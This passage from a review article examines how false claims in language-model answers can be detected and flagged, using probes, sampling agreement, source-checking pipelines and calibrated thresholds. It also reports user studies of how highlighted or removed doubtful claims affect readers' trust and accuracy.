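The older methods do reasonably well on trivia and much worse on long answers, so good results on short questions are a poor guide to how well claim flags will work. Short questions are also poor training data for long answers. For a smaller Llama model, probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, however many trivia examples they were trained on. Obeso and colleagues tested their own adaptation of semantic entropy for long text, and the six-question procedure might do better.

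The probes did well on medical answers even though they were trained without any medical prompts from that set. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues found in 2024 that a simple probe trained on short answers averaged only 0.69 and did worse on unfamiliar questions. Their probe was trained on a few hundred examples per question set, while Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 labelled answers, many of them long. More and better-matched training data could plausibly explain the difference, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

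Even the best of these probes misses more than a quarter of the invented details at that false-alarm rate, which Obeso and colleagues consider too unreliable for practical use. They also describe a more basic limit: many errors lie in the relation between correct details. For example, the false claim that Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize because of her insulin work contains no invented entity, so an entity probe has nothing obvious to mark.

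SPANUQ scores whole claims and reports higher AUROCs, from 0.91 to 0.94 across five models. These can't be compared with the figures in the table, because they measure how well the probe predicts disagreement among the model's samples. Zhang and colleagues also had five people check 2,000 randomly chosen claims against outside sources, and 18.6% were false. When they removed the 20% of claims with the highest SPANUQ scores, 10.5% of the remaining claims were false.

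By these figures, 186 of every 1,000 claims are false. Removing the 200 most doubtful claims leaves 800, of which 84 are false, so the 200 must contain 102 false claims and 98 true ones. If an interface flagged those 200, it would catch 55% of the false claims (recall), 51% of its flags would be on false claims (precision), and it would wrongly flag 12% of the true claims (false-alarm rate).

The choice of labels changes which older method looks best. When the labels measure agreement among samples, SelfCheckGPT does far better than token entropy (0.81 against 0.60). When people judge the facts, token entropy does slightly better, with 15.2% of the remaining claims false, compared with 16.1% for SelfCheckGPT. One would expect this if labels based on sampling agreement favour methods that measure it.

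The comparison also put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues gave every claim in an answer the same SelfCheckGPT score, although the original method scores each sentence. SPANUQ's own labels, which compare each claim with 20 samples, are a fairer test of sampling. Of the 2,000 hand-checked claims, 291 had a contradiction rate of at least 0.5, and 78% of those were false. Flagging these 291 would catch about 61% of the false claims and wrongly flag about 4% of the true ones. The full sampling procedure finds more false claims than the probe trained to approximate it, with a third as many false alarms.

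The probe's advantage is speed. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, Claude's judgments cost about five cents per answer, not counting the cost of generating the 20 extra answers. That is a lot for every reply in a busy chatbot but may be acceptable for a report that somebody will act on.

All of these 2025 and 2026 results come from open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which are weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026. Some evidence suggests that detection gets harder as models improve. Obeso and colleagues found that every probe did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. They suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a larger model's correct statements. CCP's poor results on OpenAI's models fit this pattern, but restricted access to probabilities and the small number of errors in GPT-4's answers could also explain them.

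### Errors that the model repeats

Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions.

Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only measures the same agreement more precisely. CCP has the same weakness. A model that gives 1962 in nearly every sample also assigns "1962" a far higher probability than any other year, so the false year gets a CCP close to 1.

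Zhang and colleagues' hand-checked claims give an idea of how common such errors are. The first three columns below are their figures, and the last is calculated from them by multiplication.

| Contradiction rate among samples | Claims | Share judged false by people | False claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
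| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

The share of false claims rises steadily with disagreement, so the measure helps identify them. But the group with the least disagreement is so large that it still contains about 91 of the 373 false claims, or one in four. A threshold of 0.5 would leave about 147 false claims (39%) unflagged.

Zhang and colleagues describe these 147 claims as confident errors that the model repeats in all its samples, but some had contradiction rates of up to 0.5, so the samples did disagree. Others may have had a low rate because only one or two samples mentioned them. Only one person judged each claim, and if that person wrongly rejected just 2% of the true claims in the first group, about 30 of its 91 errors would actually be true. One in four is therefore probably an upper estimate of the share of errors that Qwen3-14B repeats consistently.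 The share could be quite different in other models.

High disagreement between samples can also mislead, since about 65 of the 291 claims with a contradiction rate of at least 0.5 were true. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of the true claims and found that the samples really did conflict in 40 cases, so the uncertainty was real even though the claims were correct.

Probes might do better with repeated errors, since hidden states could contain signs of doubt that never show up in the samples. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility for SPANUQ, but its probe learns to give repeated false claims a low score because their training labels are near 0. The probes of Obeso and colleagues are more promising because their labels come from web searches, which can mark an error as unsupported however often the model repeats it. But their main results don't separate repeated errors from other errors,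 so the probes' lead over semantic entropy could come from catching repeated errors or from measuring ordinary doubt more accurately. To find out, researchers could sample further answers for each false detail, group the details by how often the model repeats them, and report recall for each group.

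## Checking claims against retrieved sources

A source check can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample, because it compares the claim with text from outside the model. It usually has four steps:

1. A language model turns the claim into one or more search queries.
2. A search of the web or of supplied documents returns passages.
3. A language model reads the claim alongside the passages and judges whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open.
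4. The system returns a label, ideally with the passage and a link so that the reader can inspect the evidence.

For example, a checker might test the false claim that Dorothy Hodgkin took her doctorate at Imperial College London by searching for "Dorothy Hodgkin doctorate university". The verdict then depends on the passages the search returns. The example passages below are invented.

| Retrieved passage | Verdict | Reason |
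|---|---|---|
| A university page says that Hodgkin received her doctorate from Cambridge | Contradicted | It names a different university |
| An article says that she worked with J. D. Bernal in Cambridge from 1932 | Not settled | She could have worked there and taken her doctorate elsewhere |
| A quiz site lists her among Imperial's doctoral graduates | Supported | It states the whole claim, wrongly |

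Choosing between these verdicts requires rules. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) counted a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates and places. They rejected a claim if the evidence contradicted any part of it, and chose "cannot tell" if the evidence conflicted or covered only some of the claim. Many automatic checkers have only two labels, so they mark a claim "unsupported" whether a source contradicts it or the search found nothing.

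### From FActScore to current checkers

In FActScore, the checker retrieved Wikipedia passages, placed them in a prompt with one atomic fact and the question "True or False?", and compared the probabilities that a language model gave to the two answers. Human judges found support for 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies. ChatGPT accepted 82% of those facts without the passages and 48% with them.

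Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their best automatic versions, but this is the error in the average score, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. ChatGPT was more accurate on individual facts than a smaller model, yet a version built on the smaller model often came closer to the human average. Because each flag depends on an individual verdict, the error in the average score doesn't measure how accurate the flags would be.

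SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It first rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. It then writes and runs up to five search queries before giving a verdict. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for each relevant claim, so a biography with 35 relevant claims could need 455 calls.

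Later checkers are designed to reduce the work of checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and FIRE stops searching once it can reach a verdict. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a trained model that splits an answer into claims and checks them all in a single pass, using evidence collected beforehand. EAVer groups claims about the same subject, searches once or a few times per group, and writes a short evidence note for checking all the claims in the group. With EAVer, the ten claims in the first Hodgkin biography could share one or two searches.

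Zheng and colleagues compared these checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 human-labeled claims. Macro-F1 in the table combines precision and recall, and gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. The search counts are averages over this set and another.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% | 62 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48% | 69 |
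| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% | 65 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% | 61 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% | 65 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 36% | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 61% | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42% | 72 |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, so flags based on its verdicts would catch only about 64% of them. GPT-4.1 did surprisingly well without searching. Most of the older pipelines accepted fewer unsupported claims than it did, but their macro-F1 was lower, which suggests that they rejected too many supported ones. The comparison is rough, though, because Zheng and colleagues, who developed EAVer, scored verdicts only on extracted claims that resembled a claim in the human list, and the splitters differed so much that the checkers were partly judged on different claims.

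The number of searches affects how long checking takes. If searches ran one after another and took one second each, SAFE would spend nearly two minutes searching to check one answer, and EAVer would spend about three seconds. Running the searches in parallel would shorten the wait but cost the same.

Checking claims against a supplied document avoids web searches, but rereading a long document for every claim uses many tokens. *Peerify* (2026) describes a system that checks statements in peer reviews against the manuscript under review. Retrieving only the relevant passages took about 2,200 tokens per claim, compared with 21,100 for the whole manuscript. Splitting a review into claims took a median of 8.2 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

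Letting a model take more steps isn't always worth the extra cost. In tests of citation checkers, *HALLMARK* (2026) found that a single call to a language model cost cents per citation, while multi-step versions cost two to five times more without a matching gain in accuracy.

### When the search finds nothing

A source check is more trustworthy when it accepts a claim than when it rejects one. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the authors labeled 300 claims from answers by small open models without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of the claims where the two agreed with each other. They agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

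If an interface flagged every rejected claim, about a third of the flags would mark statements that the search results supported. Some of the other flagged claims would also be true, because the two judges' "cannot tell" verdicts counted as unsupported.

Whether a checker finds support for a claim depends heavily on which sources it searches. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. A reader could see many more flags on the same text just because the designer chose an encyclopedia over the web.

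The search method also affects how claims are labelled. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge claims from medical answers using passages from a collection of 30 million. The model could label each claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or, if the evidence conflicted, "ambiguous". It labelled 26% of the claims "no evidence" with one search method but only 8% with another, using the same claims and collection.

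A designer might therefore want to flag only refuted claims, but this misses most errors. On a subset of answers whose errors clinicians had double-checked, GPT-5.4 gave the following results:

| Labels that trigger a flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 26% | 56% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 42% | 47% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 56% | 47% |

On the full set of 540 answers, recall was lower still, between 17% and 45%. The reported scores imply that only 3% to 6% of the flags matched errors the clinicians had marked, though the clinicians may have missed some. Newer and larger models didn't solve the problem. On the double-checked subset, an older Mistral model with 24 billion parameters found 35% of the errors, while GPT-5.4 found 26%, counting only refuted claims.

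Medical claims are hard to check partly because the evidence is often about a slightly different question. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. A relevant passage may give the dose per kilogram of body weight, so the checker must assume a weight and calculate the dose before comparing the two. Models also overlooked relevant passages, misread them, or gave verdicts that didn't follow from their own reasoning.

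### When the evidence misleads

A poor source can confirm an error, as the quiz site did for Imperial College, but so can a generally reliable one. Min and colleagues found Wikipedia contradicting itself about the Indian film producer Sajid Nadiadwala. The text said that the film *Kick* had brought him various awards for a first-time director, while a Wikipedia table correctly listed only one. A checker would support the false claim if it retrieved the sentence and contradict it if it retrieved the table. Restricting the search to reputable sites should help with quiz pages, but Huang and colleagues found that adding authoritative web sources did not remove the main failures in their medical tests.

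The retrieved passage may also be about a different person with the same name, as with the footballer Ann Jansson. Amatya and colleagues told their human judges to treat such evidence as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim, but an automatic checker first has to detect that the passage and the claim are about different people.

A related problem arises when the answer changes the subject. In the same study, a model was asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa. The output included a disclaimer that the model had found little, followed by a description of the well-known soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. Most of the extracted claims counted as supported, because a source check does not flag true statements about the wrong person.

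When a user supplies the documents, even a perfect check establishes only that the answer matches them. Suppose a student uploads lecture notes that wrongly date Hodgkin's Nobel Prize to 1962 and asks for a summary. The summary repeats 1962, and the checker doesn't flag it because it matches the notes. That is fine if the student only wants to know whether the summary is faithful, but a student studying for an exam could learn the wrong date.

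### Comparing and combining the two approaches

Source checks and scores based on the model's own signals make different mistakes. A source check can catch errors that the model repeats consistently, but it can also flag true claims. For example, the model may consistently give a correct detail about an obscure person that no retrieved page mentions. A source check would flag that detail, but a score based on agreement among the model's sampled answers would not.

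Invented details are the easiest errors to catch, since they tend to vary between samples and to have no source. The hardest is probably a misconception that many websites repeat, because the model may have learned it from such pages and the search may return more of them as evidence.

This suggests that combining the two methods should catch more errors than either alone, but the gain measured so far is mainly fewer searches. EAVer rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If every claim in a group gets a high rating, it gives its verdicts on that group without searching. When Zheng and colleagues removed this rule, the number of searches per answer on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 7.7, and macro-F1 fell from 74 to 72. The share of unsupported claims that EAVer accepted stayed at 36%. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in another checker, FaStFact.

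The shortcut has a weakness, because a search is most useful when the model is confident and wrong. On the other test set, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 80% of low-confidence claims and 67% of medium-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often seem familiar and lead to broad searches. For example, a search on the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which are easy to confuse.

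EAVer's confidence is also the checker's, and the checker isn't necessarily the model that wrote the answer. Researchers could test whether sampling agreement improves a source check by flagging the same human-checked claims with each method alone and with both together, then comparing recall at the same false-alarm rate.

### Gemini's double-check and other products

Google brought source checks to ordinary chatbot users with the "Double-check response" feature in Gemini. It ran only on request, after Gemini had finished its answer. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of interface design examples, describes the progress messages that users saw, from "Searching on Google" to "Check completed". Gemini then coloured individual statements. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page in a version from March 2026, explained the colours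 as follows:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that is probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Google Search found content that is probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant as a factual claim |

Orange therefore meant either contradiction or missing evidence. Users could click on a statement to see what the search had found, but they couldn't tell from the colour alone whether a source contradicted it. It is also unclear how "nothing relevant" (orange) differed from "too little information" (no colour).

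Readers could mistake a statement without colour for one that had passed the check, as they could with the sentences that Claimify discards. Gemini's checking feature also skipped code and some tables. Green meant only that similar content existed, and the linked page was not necessarily one that Gemini had used to write the answer.

Google seems to have withdrawn the feature during 2026. By October, it had retitled the same help page *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and removed the colours and the instructions for double-checking. The page doesn't mention a withdrawal, so Google may have moved or renamed the feature instead. Gemini still provides links to sources and related content for some answers.

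It is unclear whether any other major chatbot currently marks individual statements as doubtful. Source links are a poor substitute because they don't show whether anyone has compared the statement with the page. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected in 2023 from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, 36% of the supported sentences and 38% of the unsupported ones had a citation.

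## From scores to flags: thresholds, error rates and display

A designer turns claim scores into flags by choosing a threshold and a way to mark the claims that exceed it. How useful the flags are depends on the detector (the scoring method and its threshold) and on how many false claims the answer contains.

### Why precision depends on how many claims are false

Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, 8 of them false. A detector with 75% recall flags 6 of the false claims. If its false-alarm rate is 12.5%, it also flags 4 of the 32 true ones. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested had similar rates, finding 72% of invented details at a 10% false-alarm rate.

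| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| True claims | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Six of the 10 flagged claims are false, a precision of 60%, so a reader who looks up all the flagged claims finds errors in most of them. Of the 30 unflagged claims, 2 are false (6.7%).

Now suppose that only 2 of the 40 claims are false. On average, the same detector flags 1.5 of them and 4.75 of the 38 true ones. Precision falls to 1.5 out of 6.25, or 24%. About three flags in four now mark true claims, although the detector hasn't changed. In general,

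precision = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, which here means the share of claims that are false. When b is small, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits. To keep precision at 60% with 2 false claims, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%, a fifth of what it has.

Current models seem closer to the answer with 2 false claims, at least on everyday questions. The AI news site Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for its late-2025 model GPT-5.2: about 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the responses. At a 0.8% error rate, a 40-claim answer would contain 0.3 false claims on average, and the example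 detector's precision would be below 5%. Most of these answers would contain no false claims, but the detector would still flag about five claims in each.

This is a developer's own measurement of a model that newer ones have replaced. Newer system cards may not give a comparable number. For example, the hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers cases that users flagged, which aren't a random sample of answers.

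Error rates are much higher on hard questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 57% of the questions in a demanding test of factual recall and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. According to the newsletter karozieminski, this rate is the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it made something up instead of declining to answer. By these figures, about 37% of all its responses were wrong. At that base rate, the example detector would have a precision of 78%. The same detector's flags could therefore be mostly right about obscure subjects but mostly wrong about familiar ones, so a published precision figure means little without the share of false claims in the test.

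### Calibration and the choice of threshold

Claim scores are calibrated if they match the error rates that people find when they check the claims. For instance, 30% of the claims that score 0.3 should be false. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged, but scores that had been calibrated would then be half the error rate.

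The contradiction rates that Zhang and colleagues measured were fairly well calibrated, since they roughly matched the shares of claims that people judged false. When scores are less well calibrated, a developer can label a sample of claims, group them by score and replace each score with the share of false claims in its group. The new scores still depend on the base rate of false claims in the sample. In the 40-claim example, a flagged claim has a 60% chance of being false in one answer and a 24% chance in the other. A developer who calibrated the detector on answers like the first would overstate the chance of error in answers like the second, so each new model probably needs a new calibration.

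Calibrated scores allow a designer to set the threshold by weighing costs. If p is the chance that a claim is false, flagging it is worthwhile when

p > A / (A + M)

where A is the cost of flagging a true claim and M is the cost of leaving a false one unflagged. If a missed error does four times as much harm as an unnecessary flag, the designer should flag every claim with more than a 20% chance of being false. With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. These costs are hard to estimate, but a threshold for drug doses should clearly be lower than one for film trivia.

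The table shows how the example detector's results change as the designer moves the threshold. The figures are rounded to whole claims and rest on the assumption that the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves with equal spread.

| Doubt needed for a flag | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision | Unflagged claims that are false | Precision if only 2 of 40 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
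| High | 4 of 8 | 1 of 32 | 80% | 11.4% | 46% |
| Medium | 6 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 60% | 6.7% | 24% |
| Low | 7 of 8 | 8 of 32 | 47% | 4.0% | 16% |

A high threshold produces flags readers can take seriously, but it leaves half of the false claims unflagged. Lowering it catches nearly all of the false claims but also flags a quarter of the true ones. Reducing both missed false claims and wrongly flagged true ones requires a better score.

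### Setting the threshold on labelled answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that a chosen share of answers, say 80%, contains no false claim after filtering. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims instead of flagging them (an option that researchers have also tested on readers). It works as follows:

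1. People label every claim in a set of answers as true or false.
2. The system gives each claim a confidence score. High numbers mean that the claim is probably true, the reverse of the claim scores used so far.
3. For each answer, the system records the highest confidence score of any false claim. Keeping only claims above that number would remove every error from the answer. An answer without errors gets the lowest possible number.
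4. The system sorts the recorded numbers from lowest to highest and uses the one at position k as the threshold for all new answers.

The position is

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of labelled answers and α is the share of new answers that may still contain an error. Suppose there are nine labelled answers, the target is 80%, and the recorded numbers are 0.10, 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.92. Then k is 8, and the system keeps only claims that score above 0.70.

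A new answer also has a number, but it is unknown. If the new question is of the same kind as the labelled ones, that number is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps before, between and after the nine known numbers. In eight of these ten cases, it is no higher than 0.70, so the filter removes every false claim. Even random confidence scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would have to delete far more true claims.

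The guarantee is an average over questions, so a system could meet an 80% target by being right nearly always about famous people and much less often about obscure ones. It does not hold if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the labelled set, or if the developer changes the model without labelling new answers. It is also an average over possible labelled sets, so the result from any one set may differ from the target. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers per task in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

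How much text the filter deletes depends on the task. Mohri and Hashimoto used answers from GPT-4 and scored each claim by how well it agreed with five further sampled answers. They personally checked the original claims using Google. The figures below are approximate.

| Task | Gain in answers without a false claim | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | From 25% to 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google users | 15 percentage points | A quarter |
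| Mathematics problems | 15 percentage points | A tenth |

One biography described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a political activist and historian, named his party and summarised his campaigns. After filtering, it said only that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933, which is safe but not very informative. Filtering can also damage an argument because each claim is scored separately, which *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) calls "independent" scoring. In a mathematical proof, for example, the filter could keep a step and delete the one that justifies it.

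An interface could use the same threshold to flag claims instead of deleting them. The guarantee would be that at least 80% of answers have no unflagged false claims. This standard is demanding because a single missed error makes an answer fail, as happens even with the low threshold in the 40-claim example. The guarantee also does not cover precision, and about half of all claims in the biographies would carry a flag. Mohri and Hashimoto tried a weaker guarantee, that a chosen share of the remaining claims is true, but found that it saved little text from deletion.

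### Labels, numbers and colours

Designers can show the scores in several ways, the main ones of which are listed below, and some interfaces combine them. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues evaluated eight visual conventions for marking doubtful passages in summaries alone.

| Display | What a reader of the 40-claim answer sees | Main drawback |
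|---|---|---|
| Flags past a threshold | 10 marked claims and 30 plain ones | A claim just short of the threshold looks as safe as any other |
| Colour on everything | 40 claims in shades from red to green | The marks compete for attention |
| Numbers | 40 scores | They look more exact than they are |
| Verbal labels | Words such as "low confidence" or "probably" | Readers interpret the same word differently |
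| Details on demand | Small marks that open an explanation or evidence | Readers have to open them |

In *HILL*, Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) first showed nine people three clickable mock-ups of a chatbot with different signs of doubt. The participants repeatedly chose the best and worst feature from small groups, and each feature gained a point for "best" and lost one for "worst". Among ways to mark or explain doubtful passages, colour scored 14 and underlining 8, while hedged wording such as "I'm not entirely sure" scored −17. Two participants overlooked the hedged wording. Among signals about the whole answer, a grey label reading "high", "medium" or "low" scored −21, a coloured version 6 and a percentage 7.

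These are the preferences of nine people, and each mock-up showed an answer to a different question, so the topic may have affected the scores. In one mock-up, three participants mistook the coloured underlining for something else, such as a typing error or a link.

A slider that let users set a minimum confidence threshold scored 17, the highest of all, although three participants saw it as more of a toy. Leiser and colleagues left it out of the working system because they were unsure how to implement it.

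That system, HILL, has ChatGPT write an answer and then list the factual errors and subjective statements in it. The interface highlights these passages, explains them in a side panel and shows an overall confidence score. Half of the score comes from ChatGPT's rating of its own answer, 30% from the number of highlighted problems, and the remaining 20% from working source links, political slant and possible commercial interest. HILL tests whether a link works, but not whether the page supports the answer.

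Leiser and colleagues tested HILL on 128 questions. ChatGPT got 38 wrong, and HILL highlighted part of 24 of those answers, a recall of 63%. It also highlighted part of 28 of the 90 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 31%. Precision was therefore 46%. These figures count whole answers instead of claims, so they don't show whether HILL highlighted the actual error. The confidence score averaged 83.8 for correct answers and 82.4 for wrong ones, which made it almost useless for telling them apart. Only 70% of the answers were correct, so anyone who read the score as a probability would have been too confident.

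In a survey, 17 people agreed more strongly that HILL draws attention to possible errors than that ChatGPT does (6.7 against 3.7 on a 7-point scale). They also rated HILL's validity higher (6.0 against 4.8) and were less critical of statements it presented as facts (3.8 against 5.1). Leiser and colleagues acknowledge that being less critical could increase over-reliance when HILL misses an error, which it did in 14 of the 38 wrong answers. They also interviewed five people who had watched videos of the two systems. They did not measure whether HILL changed anyone's decisions.

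### Details on demand

A designer can also keep the marks small and let readers open the evidence behind them, as Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) did in *RELIC*. They first watched five people look for facts with an ordinary model interface. Four of the five checked the probabilities of single words, but agreed that these couldn't show whether the model was confident about a fact. One participant found more than three answers too many to compare, though three might not be enough.

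RELIC compares a model's answers for the reader. It splits the main answer into claims, turns each into a question, and looks for the answer in other samples from the same model. A small bar appears above a keyword such as a birth year. The blue part shows how many samples support the claim, the orange part how many contradict it, and an empty part means the samples don't mention it. Clicking the bar opens a list of alternatives, and choosing one shows the sentences it came from. Readers can also select unmarked text to check, or edit the answer and see new bars.

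Ten people used RELIC to check a model's biography of Don Featherstone. All relied mainly on the number of supporting samples, but they interpreted it differently. One participant would delete anything that most samples left out, while another would keep a minor detail as long as nothing contradicted it. Nine of the ten considered the bars and alternatives the most useful part. Four rarely used a separate list of claims, and one of these said the highlighted text took nearly all their attention.

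The alternatives helped participants fix an error that a simple flag could have missed. Most samples gave Featherstone's birthplace as Leominster, Massachusetts, but he was born in Worcester, in the same state. Two participants saw that the alternatives were all in Massachusetts and shortened the birthplace to the state, which made the claim true. Another changed the year of an award from "2007" to "2000s". Mohri and Hashimoto also describe making a claim less specific until it is safe, although their own system only deletes claims.

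People who edit with such a display may mistake consistency for accuracy. One participant felt comfortable when the orange bars turned blue, but blue only means that the new text agrees with the model's other answers. Participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use and 4.6 for their confidence in using it. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group and don't report how many errors participants caught or left in the text.

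### Colouring everything or only the doubtful parts

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared displays in two experiments with 208 IBM employees, 104 in each. Participants saw a question, an answer and a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. They rated, on 7-point scales, how much they trusted the AI system and how easy it was to determine the answer's accuracy, first for a plain version of the answer and then for six designs.

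The six designs applied each of three displays to either whole phrases or single terms. One display coloured everything on a scale from red to green, another coloured only parts with a factuality score below 0.5, and the third added numbers and coloured underlines. In the phrase versions, one wrong word lowered the score of the entire phrase.

In Experiment 1, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. The researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand. In Experiment 2, 55 participants saw a human resources question and 49 saw a medical one. The researchers inserted errors into correct answers written by a model and calculated each part's score from its similarity to the original wording.

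| Design | Trust, Exp. 1 | Trust, Exp. 2 | Ease, Exp. 1 | Ease, Exp. 2 | Average rank, Exp. 2 (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 | 5.14 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 | 2.56 |
| Phrases, below threshold | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Phrases, numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 3.56 |
| Terms, all coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 | 3.94 |
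| Terms, below threshold | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 | 4.02 |
| Terms, numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 | 5.16 |

The clearest result is that participants in Experiment 2 preferred fully coloured phrases, ranking them significantly above every other design. Participants in Experiment 1 ranked phrase and term designs separately. Colouring everything came first in both rankings, but it was clearly ahead only of plain text. When asked directly, 53% preferred phrases and 27% preferred terms. Do and Weisz reported closely matching findings in 2024, also from 104 people, so the two reports probably describe the same experiment.

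The evidence on ease is weaker. In Experiment 1, fully coloured phrases and two of the term designs were easier than plain text. In Experiment 2, no design was significantly easier than plain text, and two of the term designs were harder. Do and colleagues suggest that the number of marks may explain the change. The Beyoncé answer had 10 marked terms, the medical answer 17 and the human resources answer 39. An answer with 40 claims would be at least as crowded if an interface coloured every term.

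Trust rose with all six designs in Experiment 1 and with five in Experiment 2, although the errors in the text stayed the same. Participants may have given the system credit for pointing out its own mistakes. Do and colleagues also analysed separately the people who had first rated the answer as fairly accurate, 17 in Experiment 1 and 13 in Experiment 2. After seeing the scores, these people trusted the system less, while everyone else trusted it more. Do and colleagues read this as a sign that the displays might help people trust the system to the right degree. But people who start with unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when they rate again, so the same pattern could appear even if the displays had no effect.

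The order of the designs is another problem. Every participant saw the plain version first, so they had already read the answer and source before rating any coloured version. Practice alone could have made the later versions seem easier, and learning about the scores after the plain version could have suggested that the new designs were meant to be better.

The conditions were also very favourable to flags. About half of the first answer was wrong, and at that base rate even the example detector would have a precision of 86%. In Experiment 2, roughly a third of the marked terms were inaccurate. The people or programs that produced the scores had the correct text for comparison, so the experiments can't show how readers respond to a real detector's false alarms and missed errors. Do and colleagues also didn't ask participants to identify the false claims.

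## Whether readers catch more false claims

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 IBM employees in 22 countries long answers with and without flags and asked them to judge single statements as correct or incorrect. Participants did no better with highlights than with plain text, although the highlights marked exactly the facts that were wrong.

### Perfect flags on long biographies

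The answers were ChatGPT biographies of eight little-known people, taken from Min and colleagues' FActScore data. They averaged 154 words and 34 atomic facts. Human annotators had labeled 43% of the facts wrong. Each participant read four biographies in the role of a journalist whose reputation would suffer from mistakes. After each one, they judged one statement chosen at random from the correct and incorrect facts in the original text. They could open the person's Wikipedia page, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate.

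Each participant saw only one of five versions. The table shows how each version would treat the false year in "Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in 1962". Right judgments count as appropriate reliance, which Do and Geyer call "appropriate compliance".

| Version | What the reader would see | Right judgments | Wikipedia page opened | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | won the Nobel Prize in 1962 | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
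| False text highlighted | The same, with "in 1962" in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Correct text highlighted | The same, with "won the Nobel Prize" in blue | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False text removed | won the Nobel Prize [..] | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False text made vague | won the Nobel Prize in the 1960s | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

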